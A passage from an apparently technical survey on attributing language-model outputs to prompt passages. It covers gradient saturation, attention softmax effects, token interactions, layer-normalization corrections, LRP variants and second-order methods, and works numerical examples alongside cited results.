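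A second test, which measured how far the predicted probability fell when the highest-scoring words were erased, gave a different result. The L2 norm did better than the signed mean when the scores were computed from the model's top prediction, with an average fall of 0.315 against 0.295, but worse when they were computed from the loss, with 0.298 against 0.307.

Zaman and Belinkov blame the small differences in the second test on the unnatural sentences that erasure produces. But scores can agree across translations without measuring contributions. For example, scores based only on word rarity would probably agree quite well. The erasure test is closer to deleting a passage, and neither version has a clear advantage on it.

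### Comparing rules on worked examples

Ye and colleagues compared ways to score whole passages. In each of their prompts, one worked example determines which of two rules the model should apply. In the main experiments, they summed the token scores in each example for every method except erasure, which removed the whole example at once. Taking the maximum instead of the sum gave the same overall pattern of results. Averaging each example's token embeddings into one vector and scoring that vector made very little difference, except for gradient times input on one of the six tasks.

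These results are reassuring only for passages of similar length. The examples in a prompt are all about as long as this typical one, "Input: saw, 2, Output: saw, 4", so a rule that favours long passages has little effect on their ranking. Web pages and contracts vary far more in length.

In one follow-up experiment, Ye and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reason step by step before it answered, and calculated how much of the total score went to this reasoning and how much to the worked examples.

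| Method | Share on the reasoning, using sums | Share on the reasoning, using maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Gradient times input | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 7.5% |
| Erasure | 82.1% | 82.1% |

For two of the methods, the sum gives the reasoning much more weight than the maximum does, presumably because the reasoning was much longer than any single example. With integrated gradients, the reasoning got nearly half of the score under the sum and less than a tenth under the maximum. Gradient times input hardly changes, perhaps because its signed scores partly cancel. Erasure gives the same figure under both rules because it has no token scores to combine. Each method's accuracy at picking out the decisive example changed by at most five percentage points, so the choice of rule made little difference when comparing examples with each other.

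### Averages in an attribution graph

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average token scores as part of a method called CAGE. Ordinary scores for a late sentence miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier sentences, so they designed CAGE to include it.

For each sentence of the response, CAGE scores everything that comes before it, both the prompt and the earlier sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the first sentence gets 0.8 of its weight from passage 1 and 0.2 from passage 2, and the second gets 0.3 from passage 2 and 0.7 from the first sentence. Passage 1 then has an influence of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on the second sentence, even though its direct score is zero, and passage 2 has an influence of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

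Integrated gradients produces a score for every pair of tokens, so Walker and Ewetz average the scores over each pair of sentences. If a prompt sentence has 12 tokens and a response sentence has 10, the sentence-pair score is the mean of 120 token-pair scores. Their perturbation method requires no averaging because it replaces a whole sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the fall in log-probability.

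In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) also averaged token scores over sentences to explain news summaries. For their deletion-based method, they removed whole sentences. Integrated gradients did best overall in their tests, despite the averaging.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models and three sets of tasks: repeating facts from the prompt, solving arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and answering multi-step questions. They removed the prompt's sentences cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring, and plotted the probability of the output after each removal. A smaller area under the curve meant that the method had better identified the sentences that mattered. CAGE beat the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, which covered five scoring methods and two versions of the measure.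 The improvement averaged 11% to 16%, depending on the tasks and models.

Another test was whether each sentence needed for an arithmetic answer got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence because sentences that are all necessary can have very different deletion effects.

The removal test also allows a comparison between averaged gradient scores and direct sentence scores. These are the areas for the two 8-billion-parameter models, with CAGE applied to both methods:

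| Tasks | Model | Integrated gradients, averaged | Perturbation of whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating facts | Llama 3 | 0.290 | 0.227 |
| Repeating facts | Qwen 3 | 0.202 | 0.159 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen 3 | 0.196 | 0.154 |
| Multi-step questions | Llama 3 | 0.412 | 0.307 |
| Multi-step questions | Qwen 3 | 0.361 | 0.230 |

With the two smaller models included, perturbation did better in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. Part of this lead comes from the test, which removes sentences in the same way as the perturbation method. Averaging may also account for some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these figures, because the two methods differ both in their basic scores and in whether they need averaging. Repeating the test with sums or maxima of the same token scores would help separate the effect of averaging from that of the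 basic scores.

Scaling and removing negative scores are aggregation choices too. Walker and Ewetz tested them on 100 multi-step questions, using the perturbation method and the larger Qwen model from the table. The area was 0.214 with the raw signed scores, 0.212 with negative scores removed, and 0.186 with scaling added. Nearly all of the improvement came from scaling.

Both steps lose information that deletion provides. In the lighthouse example, passage 1 makes the answer slightly less likely, but CAGE would give it the same zero as the ferry timetable. The weights for each sentence also always add up to 1, whether the model would have written the sentence without the prompt or the sentence depends on it completely. The scores can rank passages but can't predict how far the answer's probability would fall if one were deleted.

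## Saturation: when the slope is flat but deletion matters

A passage can have almost no gradient even though deleting it would ruin the answer. The usual cause is saturation, where a small change in the input barely affects the output but a large change affects it a lot. No aggregation rule can correct for this, because the token scores don't contain the missing information.

### A curve that levels off

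Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), at x = 1 and with a baseline of 0. The curve completes half of its rise by x = 0.14 and then levels off just below 1. Removing the input lowers f from 0.993 to 0. The slope at x = 1 is 5 × exp(−5), or 0.034, so gradient times input is also 0.034, about a thirtieth of the effect of removing the input.

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from zero to the input, and the exact integral recovers 0.993. Approximating the integral with evenly spaced steps gives a lower value because few of them land on the steep part of the curve. Five steps give 0.58, twenty give 0.87 and a hundred give 0.97.

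A more extreme example, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) takes from Sundararajan and colleagues, is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both zero, but removing the input by setting x to 0 lowers f by 1.

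Trained networks have flat regions too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the pixels of thirty random photographs by a factor between 0 and 1 and recorded how strongly an image classifier favoured its top class. For most of the photographs, the output had already levelled off at a factor of 0.2.

### Confident answers

A language model's last step is a softmax, which converts the scores for all possible next tokens (logits) into probabilities that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly all the probability, a small change in its logit barely changes its probability.

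If a token has probability p, its log-odds are L = log(p / (1 − p)). Then log p = −log(1 + exp(−L)), and the slope of log p with respect to L is 1 − p. The gradient of log p is therefore 1 − p times the gradient of L, which shows how much is lost to saturation.

Suppose that deleting a passage lowers the probability of the response from 0.999 to 0.01. The log-probability falls by 4.60, and the log-odds fall by 11.50, from 6.91 to −4.60. Before the deletion, the slope of log-probability with respect to log-odds is only 0.001, so the first-order estimate of the fall in log-probability is 0.001 × 11.50 = 0.0115. Even this calculation favors the gradient method, because it uses the exact change in log-odds, which the method would also have to estimate.

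The estimate gets worse as the model gets more confident. In each row below, deletion lowers the probability to 0.01.

| Probability before deletion | Slope, 1 − p | Estimated fall in log-probability | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 4.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 4.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.092 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0115 | 4.60 |

For a one-token response, high confidence doesn't change the order of the passages. The gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so confidence shrinks every passage's score by the same factor. However, the scores become useless for predicting the size of a deletion effect or for comparing a confident answer with a less confident one.

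With several tokens, the order can change because each token has its own factor. In the lighthouse reply, the factors are 0.10 for "It", 0.05 for "closed", 0.02 for "in" and 0.05 for "1954". The gradient therefore gives the choice of "It" twice the weight of the choice of "1954", although nearly all of the effect of deleting passage 2 comes from "1954".

If the model were 99.9% sure of "1954", the factor for the year would be 0.001. Suppose that deleting passage 2 then lowers the probability of "1954" to 0.01, and that deleting passage 4, the Ada Morrow passage, lowers the log-odds of "It" by 1, which takes its probability from 0.90 to 0.77. The first-order estimates of the fall in log-probability are 0.0115 for passage 2 and 0.10 for passage 4, so passage 4 ranks first. The actual falls are 4.60 for passage 2 and 0.16 for passage 4.

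### Scoring logits or log-odds

Differentiating the log-odds of each response token, instead of its log-probability, removes the factor 1 − p. In the example, the estimates become 11.50 for passage 2 and 1 for passage 4, which is the right order. Differentiating the plain probability doesn't help, because its slope with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is about as small as 1 − p when p is near 1. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found few noticeable differences between using probabilities and their logarithms in preliminary tests on image classifiers.

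Raw logits also avoid the flat softmax, but their gradients can change even when the probabilities don't. Adding the same input-dependent number to every logit has this effect. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier this way, which badly distorted the explanations computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

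Log-odds don't have this weakness, because they depend only on differences between logits. A formula in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) helps to explain why. It concerns Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images, but the same algebra gives the gradient of a token's probability:

gradient of p = p × Σₖ pₖ × (gradient of the token's logit − gradient of logit k), summed over all other tokens k

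The differences in brackets cancel anything that raises all the logits equally. The weights pₖ add up to 1 − p, so the whole sum shrinks as p approaches 1. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of the log-odds, which removes this shrinkage but keeps the comparison with other tokens. The contrastive scores of Yin and Neubig have the same advantage, since the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

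Using log-odds changes the quantity that the scores explain. If deleting a passage lowers a token's probability from 0.999999 to 0.999, its log-odds fall by 6.9 but its log-probability falls by only 0.001. A passage can therefore get a high log-odds score when deleting it would make almost no practical difference. A fair test measures the deletion effect in log-odds too.

A network can also saturate before the final softmax. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* found that the logits and the outputs of intermediate layers levelled off.

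### Attention that has already settled

A second softmax, inside the attention layers, can also flatten the slope. Attention lets each position in the text collect information from other positions. The model compares a query from the collecting position with a key from each position it might read, which gives one attention score per position. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the positions' values, which are the vectors that hold the information.

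Let a be the attention score of one position, s its weight, and R the sum of exp(score) over all the other positions. Then

s = exp(a) / (exp(a) + R)

and the quotient rule gives

ds/da = exp(a) × R / (exp(a) + R)² = s(1 − s).

The slope of the weight s with respect to a is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at s = 0.99. Lowering a by 9.2 reduces s from 0.99 to 0.01, a fall of 0.98. Multiplying the starting slope by 9.2 gives a fall of only 0.09.

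The gradient doesn't vanish completely, because a token's embedding also determines its value. The slope of the layer's output with respect to that value is the weight s, so a weight of 0.99 passes nearly all of the gradient. Suppose one position has weight 0.99 and value 1, and another has weight 0.01 and value −1, so that the output is 0.98. Removing the first position moves all the attention to the second and lowers the output by 1.98, to −1. Half of this drop, 0.99, is the loss of the first position's own contribution, which gradient times input for the value gives exactly. The other half comes from the attention moving to the second position. The output's slope with respect to the attention score is only 0.0198, so a first-order estimate misses most of this second half.

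*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that this happens in language models. The researchers swapped internal quantities between two prompts, such as one about Barcelona and Spain and one about Beijing and China. They measured the effect on the log-probability of the answer and compared it with a first-order estimate from gradients. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many queries and keys with large real effects got low estimates. In these cases, the swap had often changed the attention weights a lot.

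Their remedy is to recompute the attention softmax exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes, and it removed many of the errors. But it needs the queries and keys from a second prompt. To score a passage, the second prompt would be the original without that passage, and running the model on it already gives the deletion effect.

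### Attention self-repair

The gradient for an attention score can vanish even at a weight of 0.5, where the softmax is steepest. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call the cause attention self-repair. When one score drops, the softmax moves its weight to other positions, which may supply the same information.

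Their argument starts from z, the logit of the predicted token. Let gₖ be the slope of z with respect to the attention weight sₖ. Raising the score aⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers each other weight at the rate sⱼsₖ. Adding up the effects on z, and using the fact that the weights sum to 1, gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all other positions k.

Each term is small if position k has little weight, or if positions j and k affect the output equally. When every position with substantial weight has the same slope g, the gain from attending more to one cancels the loss from attending less to the others. The gradient of the score is then close to zero, however much the positions matter together. (The formula also covers the case of a single position with weight 0.99, where all the other weights are small.)

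In their example, three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing both lowers the output to 0. The gradient of each score is zero, but gradient times input is 0.5 for each of the first two values.

The zero gradients are misleading if both positions are in one passage, because deleting that passage removes both and lowers the output by 1. If the positions are in two passages that state the same fact, deleting just one has no effect in this example, so zero is the correct estimate.

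Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important attention weights, counting cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. Every input had some, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. They chose the thresholds to get a manageable set of cases, so the counts don't show how much self-repair distorts the score of a typical passage.

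### A softer softmax on the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the backward pass. It recomputes each attention softmax after dividing the scores by a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.91 and 0.09, and s(1 − s) rises from 0.0099 to 0.083.

The softer weights also weaken the cancellation in self-repair. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the product in the formula for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to about 0.031 because the third position, whose value is different, has more weight.

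The full method, GIM, makes two more changes to the backward pass. Language models repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size, which partly compensates for any component that shrinks. GIM therefore treats the rescaling factor as a constant. It also halves the gradient at certain products, where an ordinary gradient would count the same input twice. A token's score is the dot product of this modified gradient with the difference between the token's embedding and that of a blank space.

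Edin and colleagues tested GIM on six classification datasets and seven models with up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced tokens with blanks, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the average fall in the output as a share of its original value. Across the six datasets, their figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model average 0.41 for gradient times input, 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.67 for GIM. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies the backward pass, averages 0.65.

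Very little of this improvement comes from the softer softmax. The researchers also removed each change in turn, using five of the models. These are averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Version | Average relative fall in output |
|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 |
| Without the softer softmax | 0.66 |
| Without the constant rescaling factor | 0.55 |
| Without the halving at products | 0.36 |

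The softer softmax helps slightly more in a companion test, which removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, so a smaller fall is better. Leaving it out raises the average from 0.29 to 0.32. Adding it alone to the plain gradient method doesn't help in the first test, where the average goes from 0.38 to 0.37. The softer softmax did bring gradients closer to the joint effect of suppressing two attention scores, as Edin and colleagues intended, but it seems to matter much less for token scores than the other two changes.

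*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reports a comparison that supports the same conclusion. The paper ranks internal components, such as attention heads, on 12 combinations of task and model. To score a ranking, it keeps only the highest-ranked components, replaces the others with their values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. The score is the average over different numbers of kept components, and higher is better.

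| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

AttnLRP has similar rules for rescaling and products but leaves the softmax unmodified, and it does as well as GIM. Matryoshka Attribution does far better than both. It learns its ranking by training to keep the right components, which is also what the test measures.

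The gradient through the attention scores is still worth keeping. RelP, another method in the comparison, treats attention weights as constants and scores 0.72. Restoring ordinary gradients through the attention scores raises this to 0.85. All these results concern components inside the model, so they are only indirect evidence about passages. Both sets of tests also remove many components at once, which favours methods that estimate joint effects over those that estimate the effect of a single deletion.

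### What integrated gradients repairs

Integrated gradients handles confident outputs well. If the log-odds rise in a straight line from −4.60 to 6.91 along the path, the slope 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.001, and its average multiplied by 11.50 gives the full 4.60 change in log-probability. Five steps give 3.47 and twenty give 4.32, while the slope at the real prompt alone gives 0.0115.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation, using small recurrent networks with known workings and adjustable saturation. The method was much more resistant to saturation than gradient times input, but its scores still shifted as saturation increased.

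Using too few steps can leave much of the problem unsolved, as the jump from 0.82 to 1.30 in Arora and colleagues' comparison suggests. Going from 10 steps to 30 made no further difference there (1.29). If the output levels off after a fifth of the path, as it did for most of the photographs, only about 4 of 20 evenly spaced steps fall where the output is still changing.

More steps can't help if an attention layer stays saturated along the whole path. Many current language models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. Halving every embedding then leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged, so along a path from zero embeddings to the real ones, the weights barely change except very close to zero. Other starting points avoid this but require assumptions about what an absent passage looks like.

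Integrated gradients would come closer to deletion if the path moved only one passage to the baseline, instead of all of them together. By completeness, the passage's score would then equal the effect of replacing it with the baseline. But two forward passes, one at each end of the path, are enough to compute this effect, and the steps in between only divide it among the passage's tokens.

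## Nonlinearity: when tokens and passages act together

A token's gradient describes the effect of a small change to that token while all the others stay fixed, but deleting a passage removes all of its tokens at once. If the tokens' effects depend on each other, the sum of their scores can differ from the effect of deleting the passage, even where the slope is steep and every token's score is correct.

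### What the slope leaves out

Suppose that deleting a passage means setting its tokens' embeddings to zero. Summed gradient times input estimates the effect from the slopes at the full prompt. A second-order Taylor expansion also allows for the way the slopes change as the embeddings shrink:

deletion effect ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · xᵢ − ½ Σᵢ xᵢᵀHᵢᵢxᵢ − ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢᵀHᵢⱼxⱼ

All sums run over the tokens in the passage. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. Its block Hᵢⱼ describes how fast the gradient for token i changes as the embedding of token j changes.

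- The first term is summed gradient times input.
- The second term is own-token curvature, the change in a token's slope as that token itself shrinks. For a² + b at a = 1, the slope for a is 2 and the second derivative is 2, so the estimate becomes 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, which is exactly right.
- The third term is the interaction within the passage, the change in one token's slope as another token shrinks.

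Tokens in other passages have no term here because they stay in the prompt, and the slopes already reflect their presence. If someone deletes two passages P and Q together, the joint effect is, to second order, the sum of the two separate effects minus the interaction between the passages, x_PᵀH_PQx_Q.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact error of the first-order estimate as ½|ΔᵀHΔ|, where Δ is the total shift in the embeddings and H is the Hessian at some point between the full input and the reduced one. If the curvature is constant, doubling the shift quadruples the error. The shift in a deletion is as long as the embeddings, and a longer passage also has more pairs of tokens that could interact. A passage of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, compared with 20 terms that each involve a single token.

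### A product of three numbers

The function f = xyz has no own-token curvature, so any error at (2, 3, 4) comes from interaction. Its value there is 24, and setting any one input to zero lowers it to 0.

The slope for x is yz = 12, so gradient times input for x is 2 × 12 = 24. It is also 24 for y (3 × 8) and for z (4 × 6). Integrated gradients from zero scales all three inputs by α, which runs from 0 to 1, so the slope for x becomes 12α². The average of that slope is 4, so x gets 2 × 4 = 8, and so do y and z.

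Now let x and y be two tokens in one passage, with z in another.

| Method | x | y | z | x and y as one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose f = xyz, with x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4, and the passage consists of tokens x and y. Gradient times input is 24 for each token, which matches the drop in f when that token alone is set to zero. The passage's sum is therefore 48, twice the drop of 24 from deleting both tokens. If we instead scale the passage by a factor c, then f = 24c², which falls by 24 as c goes from 1 to 0 but has a slope of 48 at c = 1. The difference of 24 equals the interaction term, which is xy times the second derivative of f with respect to x and y. That derivative is z = 4, so the term is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

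Deleting the passage removes the whole 24. The integrated gradients total for the passage is too small because the method divides the 24 among all three inputs and assigns a third of it to z, which is outside the passage.

When m tokens in one passage are multiplied together, the passage's summed gradient times input is m times the effect of deleting it. This can change the ranking of passages. The passage with x and y scores 48, although deleting it lowers the output by 24. It would rank above a passage that scores 30 because its deletion lowers the output by 30 through a single token.

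Summed saliency can also understate the effect of deleting a passage. If a passage states the same fact twice, the output may behave like the earlier example a + b − ab, so the passage scores 0 although its deletion effect is 1.

Adding the second-order terms doesn't always help. If x, y and z are all in one passage, the first-order estimate is 72, the second-order estimate is 72 − 72 = 0, and the true effect is 24. The estimate is correct only after adding the third-order term, 24.

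### Questions that need two facts

Products like this are a simple way to represent questions that combine facts. Suppose someone asks the model from the first section, "For how many years was the Harwick lighthouse in use?" The answer, 83, depends on both the opening date in passage 1 and the closing date in passage 2. Suppose the model gives "83" a probability of 0.90 with both passages and 0.02 if either or both are missing.

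Deleting passage 1 lowers the log-probability by 3.81, and so does deleting passage 2. Deleting both also lowers it by 3.81, although the separate effects sum to 7.61. If these two one-sentence passages were combined into a single passage, summing even perfect estimates of each sentence's effect would give twice the effect of deleting the combined passage.

Integrated gradients would do better on the combined paragraph. With a baseline that blanks only these two sentences, their scores add up to 3.81. If the model uses the sentences symmetrically, each gets about 1.90, which is only half of its own deletion effect. If the answer also needed a third fact from another passage, and the baseline blanked that too, the paragraph's total would be less than its deletion effect, as the score of 16 is in the product example.

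It's hard to know how common such strong interactions are. Liu and colleagues found that sentence effects nearly add up to paragraph effects, which suggests that most paragraphs in their data don't have them. The exceptions probably occur with questions that need several facts from the same paragraph.

### Normalization layers

The entries of a single token's embedding also interact, because language models repeatedly normalize their vectors. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1). The vector (6, 2) also becomes (1, −1), because doubling a vector doubles its standard deviation and the division cancels the change.

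This is a problem for gradient times input, which measures the effect of scaling a vector slightly. If scaling has no effect, the score is zero, however much the model depends on the vector's direction. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive how much of the score survives:

total score before normalization = (1 − V / (V + ε)) × total score after it

V is the variance of the entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With V = 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 passes through.

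Real models don't lose this much, because of residual connections. Each block of the network adds its output to the vector it received, so the original vector also travels past the block unchanged. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe, many models normalize the vector only on its way into the block. The output of such a layer is

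v + F(normalized v)

where F is the attention or feed-forward computation. Suppose that v contributes 1 to the final output directly and 3 through F. Scaling v by c then gives an output of c + 3, so gradient times input is 1. Setting v to zero removes both parts (if F adds nothing for a zero vector), so the true effect is 4. The score includes the direct part and misses the part that went through the block.

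Later layers normalize the sum of the two parts. Shrinking v changes the direction of this sum because the part from F stays the same size, so the later layers do respond and the loss is only partial. The size of the loss probably varies a lot between tokens, depending on how much of their influence comes from the original embedding and how much from what the blocks add.

Integrated gradients from zero doesn't easily fix this. In the example, the output stays close to c + 3 until c is almost zero, then drops by 3 in a tiny interval. Twenty evenly spaced steps give a score of about 1, nearly the same as the single slope.

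Tokens with small embeddings can have large gradient norms for a reason unrelated to their importance. Halving a vector before normalization doubles the gradient with respect to it, because a shift of the same length turns the shorter vector further.

To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass. Normalization then becomes linear, and in the example the score rises from 1 to 4 if F is linear. GIM includes the same change and did clearly worse without it, so normalization also has an effect in practice.

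### Relevance propagation

Attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Without the softmax, the result would be a product of a query, a key and a value. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input generally doesn't preserve its total through an attention head, so some heads may count for too much or too little. They recommend treating the attention weights as constants.

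With both changes, gradient times input becomes a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the model's output, dividing each unit's relevance (its share of the output) among the unit's inputs. If a unit with a relevance of 5 computes 7 + 3 = 10, its inputs get 3.5 and 1.5. In a purely linear network, the final scores equal the deletion effects.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested how well two versions of LRP match deletion in networks that aren't linear:

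- CP-LRP is Ali and colleagues' version. It sends all the relevance of an attention layer's output to the values and none to the attention weights, so it never passes through the softmax.
- AttnLRP, which did about as well as GIM in the comparisons in the last section, sends half to the values and half to the weights. The second half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. Arras and colleagues point out that the rule for the softmax is the same as gradient times input for that layer.

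Both take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

You et al. use the product xyz at (2, 3, 4) to show that AttnLRP's equal split makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. If the network computes xy first and then multiplies by z, the output of 24 splits into 12 for z and 12 for xy, which splits again into 6 for x and 6 for y. If it computes yz first, the scores are 12 for x and 6 each for y and z. For a passage made of x and y, the total would be 12 in the first case and 18 in the second, while deletion gives 24 in both.

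They found the same problem in small attention networks without a softmax, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Two networks with the same weights computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with deletion effects. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with deletion effects, so a method can give the same scores for the same function and still not match deletion.

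The main experiment used BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. You et al. hid one token at a time from the attention layers and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class. They then correlated these changes with each method's token scores, averaging over reviews. The texts in the SST dataset are short, and those in the IMDB dataset are longer. Attention rollout, another method in the comparison, multiplies attention weights across layers.

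| Method | Correlation with deletion, SST | Correlation with deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. On SST, skipping it only in the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it everywhere. On IMDB, skipping it in just the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while skipping it in the first seven to nine gave the best result, 0.30. The softmax rule evidently causes some of the error on SST's short texts, but it can't be the main reason for the poor agreement on IMDB's long ones.

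These correlations are for single tokens, and a second test suggests that passages may behave differently. For IMDB, the researchers also removed chunks of 16 tokens one after another, starting once with the most relevant chunk and once with the least relevant. They measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap means a better ranking. CP-LRP scored 6.75, AttnLRP 6.36, and the single-token deletion effects 3.14. Deleting tokens one at a time was a worse guide to the effect of removing chunks than either version of LRP, perhaps because the rest of a long review makes up for any one missing word. A high correlation with single-token deletion wouldn't guarantee a good passage score.

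This may also explain an apparent conflict with Arora et al., who found that restoring gradients through the attention scores improved a method that had treated attention weights as constants. Their test removed many components together, while the correlations in the table are for one token at a time. You et al. also tested only a classifier, so it's uncertain whether skipping the softmax would improve agreement for a model that writes answers from long prompts.

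### Scores that use second derivatives

Since the error comes from curvature, one could try to measure the curvature. The full Hessian is far too large to compute, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,000 numbers per token would need a table of 4 million by 4 million entries. However, multiplying the Hessian by any one vector takes only a small multiple of the computation for a gradient.

HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues presented in April 2026, uses such products. Its score for a token is

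gate × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect)

The gate estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted word through the attention layers. The curvature term uses products with random vectors to estimate the size of the token's second derivatives. The masking effect is how much masking the token changes the model's probabilities for the next word, expressed as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

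This score differs from the second-order expansion of the deletion effect because it has no first-order term. It is also never negative, so it can't identify a passage that makes the answer less likely. The curvature estimate in the main formula uses only the token's own block of the Hessian, Hᵢᵢ, so it omits the interactions between tokens, which cause the entire error in the product example.

HETA also needs more computation than the deletion it might replace. Its masking term requires one model run per token, whereas deletion requires one per passage. For a prompt of 512 tokens in 40 passages, HETA needs 512 masked runs plus the curvature computation, while deletion needs 40 runs.

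Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Its lead over other methods depends heavily on the measure. One test perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how much the model's predictions shift. In this test, using GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on a task with distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients scored 1.87. When the researchers deleted tokens in order of their attribution scores on the same task, HETA scored 0.60, the next-best method 0.59, and integrated gradients 0.52.

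The paper's results on a set of 2,000 questions are hard to interpret. Each prompt joined an irrelevant passage to one that contained the answer, a setup close to the problem of finding the right passage. The measure was the share of the total score on the relevant words minus the share on the irrelevant passage. This difference can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA.

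In one faithfulness test, the error was 0.108 with equal weights on curvature and masking, 0.179 with masking alone, and 0.254 with curvature alone. In another set of tests, removing the curvature term did less damage than removing either the masking term or the gate. Second derivatives seem to add useful information to a method that already masks each token, but they aren't a good substitute for masking.

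### Estimating deletion effects from higher-order terms

The sketching algorithm that Liaw and colleagues published in November 2026 estimates the effects of deletion itself, using terms beyond the first order. It takes derivatives with respect to one masking weight per passage (0 for visible, 1 for hidden) instead of the thousands of numbers that represent each token.

Let φ be the log-probability of the response as a function of these weights. Raising the weight of passage i alone from 0 to 1 gives

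φ(passage i hidden) = φ(full prompt) + aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ + …

where aᵢ is the slope, bᵢ is half the second derivative with respect to that weight, cᵢ is a sixth of the third derivative, and so on. The weight hides all of a passage's tokens together, so these terms already include every interaction between them. There is no need to add up token scores.

Backpropagation gives the slopes for all the passages at once. The second derivatives are harder, because they lie on the diagonal of a Hessian that also contains all the interactions between different passages. The algorithm extracts them with random vectors. Take a simplified case with two passages and the Hessian

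| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Passage 2 | 1 | 4 |

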